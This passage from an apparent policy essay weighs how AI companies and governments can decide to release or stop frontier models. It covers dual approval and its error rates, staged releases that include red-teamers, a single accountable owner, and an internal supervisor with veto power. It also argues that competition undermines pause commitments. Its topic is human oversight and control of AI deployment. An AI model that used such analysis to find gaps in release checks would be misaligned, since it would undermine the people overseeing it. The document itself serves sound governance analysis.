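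Both the department and the judge must therefore agree before anyone stops a model. If each recognised an unsafe model 80 percent of the time and wrongly objected to a safe one 10 percent of the time, they would let 36 percent of unsafe models through and stop 1 percent of safe ones. Two equally accurate reviewers would have the same error rates if either could approve a release alone. The real rates would differ because the company would run its own checks first and the judge would see the department's evidence, but the bill would still make stopping a model harder than releasing one. Requiring a judge's approval makes more sense for a long suspension than for the first few days.

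Other proposals in Congress would give the government more power. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the House FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and Senate negotiators were drafting a similar power and a legal duty of care for AI companies. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines existing laws that protect people from automated decisions in banking, medicine, employment and education, and finds that none requires a way for either the firm or an outsider to stop the system.

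### Releasing in stages

Staged release reduces the harm from mistakenly approving an unsafe model, however the company makes the decision. Suppose the first stage does a tenth of the harm of a full release and lets the company catch half of the unsafe models that reviewers missed. If fully releasing an unsafe model does 100 units of harm, a staged release does 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 units on average.

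A majority panel approves about 5 unsafe models and 923 safe ones per 1,000. Staging every release is then worthwhile if delaying a safe model does less than a quarter of the harm of blocking it. One executive deciding alone approves 10 unsafe models and 855 safe ones, and staging is then worthwhile if the delay does up to about half as much harm as blocking. A company therefore gains more from releasing in stages when its review before release is weaker.

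Governments have also asked for staged releases. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the American government asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government began to relax its restrictions on Anthropic on 26 June by letting a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, days before Fable 5 returned to the public.

The company learns from a release stage only if that stage's users do what later users will do. Vetted partners will not try to misuse the model, so they may find its bugs but miss ways around its safeguards. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic and outside testers, including American and British government teams, had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, but the Amazon report reached the government within three days of the public release. Each stage should therefore include some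 people whose job is to attack the model.

If a company plans to publish a model's weights, the order of the release stages matters more than their number. Hosting the model first lets the company learn from real use while it can still withdraw access. Once it publishes the weights, no later stage can limit the harm.

### The case for one accountable person

One person can act faster than a committee, and in an emergency a few hours may matter. One person also cannot use a vote to avoid responsibility. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person, not a committee, to own every consequential decision about a frontier model. They argue that on some committees responsibility spreads so thinly that nobody has to answer for the result. This matches the finding that members who expected to account for a decision individually took fewer risks and decided better.

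Their proposal requires a written record before anyone acts. It would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and, later, what happened. The public would see a summary naming the decision's owner. Only an outside supervisor would see the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object without being punished. The record would fill a gap that other researchers have found. Stelling and colleagues report that most companies' policies leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto, and the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

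The supervisor would lead a team inside each company, with the same access as employees and funding from a pool that all the companies pay into. She would not report to the chief executive. She could block any action on a short published list, including releasing a model above a stated level of capability, starting a training run above a stated size, and letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment. This power would be useful only if she were willing to use it. The Swiss financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

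Naming an owner can also make decisions worse. If people expect blame for every bad outcome, they will choose whatever is easiest to defend, like surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investigators to judge the process and ignore the outcome. The bypass-surgery experiment suggests this is hard, because even people who said outcomes should not count rated a decision lower when the patient died. Investigators could reduce the problem by assessing the record before they learn what the model did, though this would rarely be possible after a public disaster.

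The evidence for the proposal is thin. The proposal rests on theories of governance and 50 older safeguards, such as referees, quarantine and bank supervision, which the group chose as illustrations. The group acknowledges that the theories don't show the measures would work, and that three of its four members work on tools for this kind of decision review.

Still, a release can have one owner and require several approvals. The chief executive can sign for it and answer for it even if a safety officer and an outside supervisor must also agree. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves want two people to approve running a system that acts too fast for anyone to intervene, because they consider that decision irreversible. The strongest reasons for a single decision-maker, speed and clear blame, apply more to suspending a model than to releasing one, since a company can nearly always postpone a release.

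### Rivals

Even a well-designed internal panel cannot stop another company from releasing a dangerous model. Suppose five companies each develop a model with the same dangerous capability, and their reviewers err independently at the rates in the first table of designs. If one executive decides at each company, the chance that at least one of the five releases its model is 67 percent. With majority committees it is 42 percent, and with two officers who must agree it is 18 percent. If four companies use two officers and the fifth, under commercial pressure, approves unsafe models 60 percent of the time, the chance rises to 66 percent. If the companies used similar tests, they would make more of the same mistakes and most of these figures would be lower, but the least careful company would still have the largest effect on the risk.

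This is a problem for companies, but they can also use it as an excuse. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their own risk against their competitors', which could lower standards across the industry. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the promise depend on what competitors do.

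An outside body with a veto over every company would close this gap within one country. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest starting with a contract whose stops on training and release take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, so that no signatory has to slow down alone. They accept that a contract binds only the companies that choose to sign, and that lasting control will need a law. Even a law would not reach a foreign developer that publishes its weights, because a supervisor would have no company in the country to work inside.
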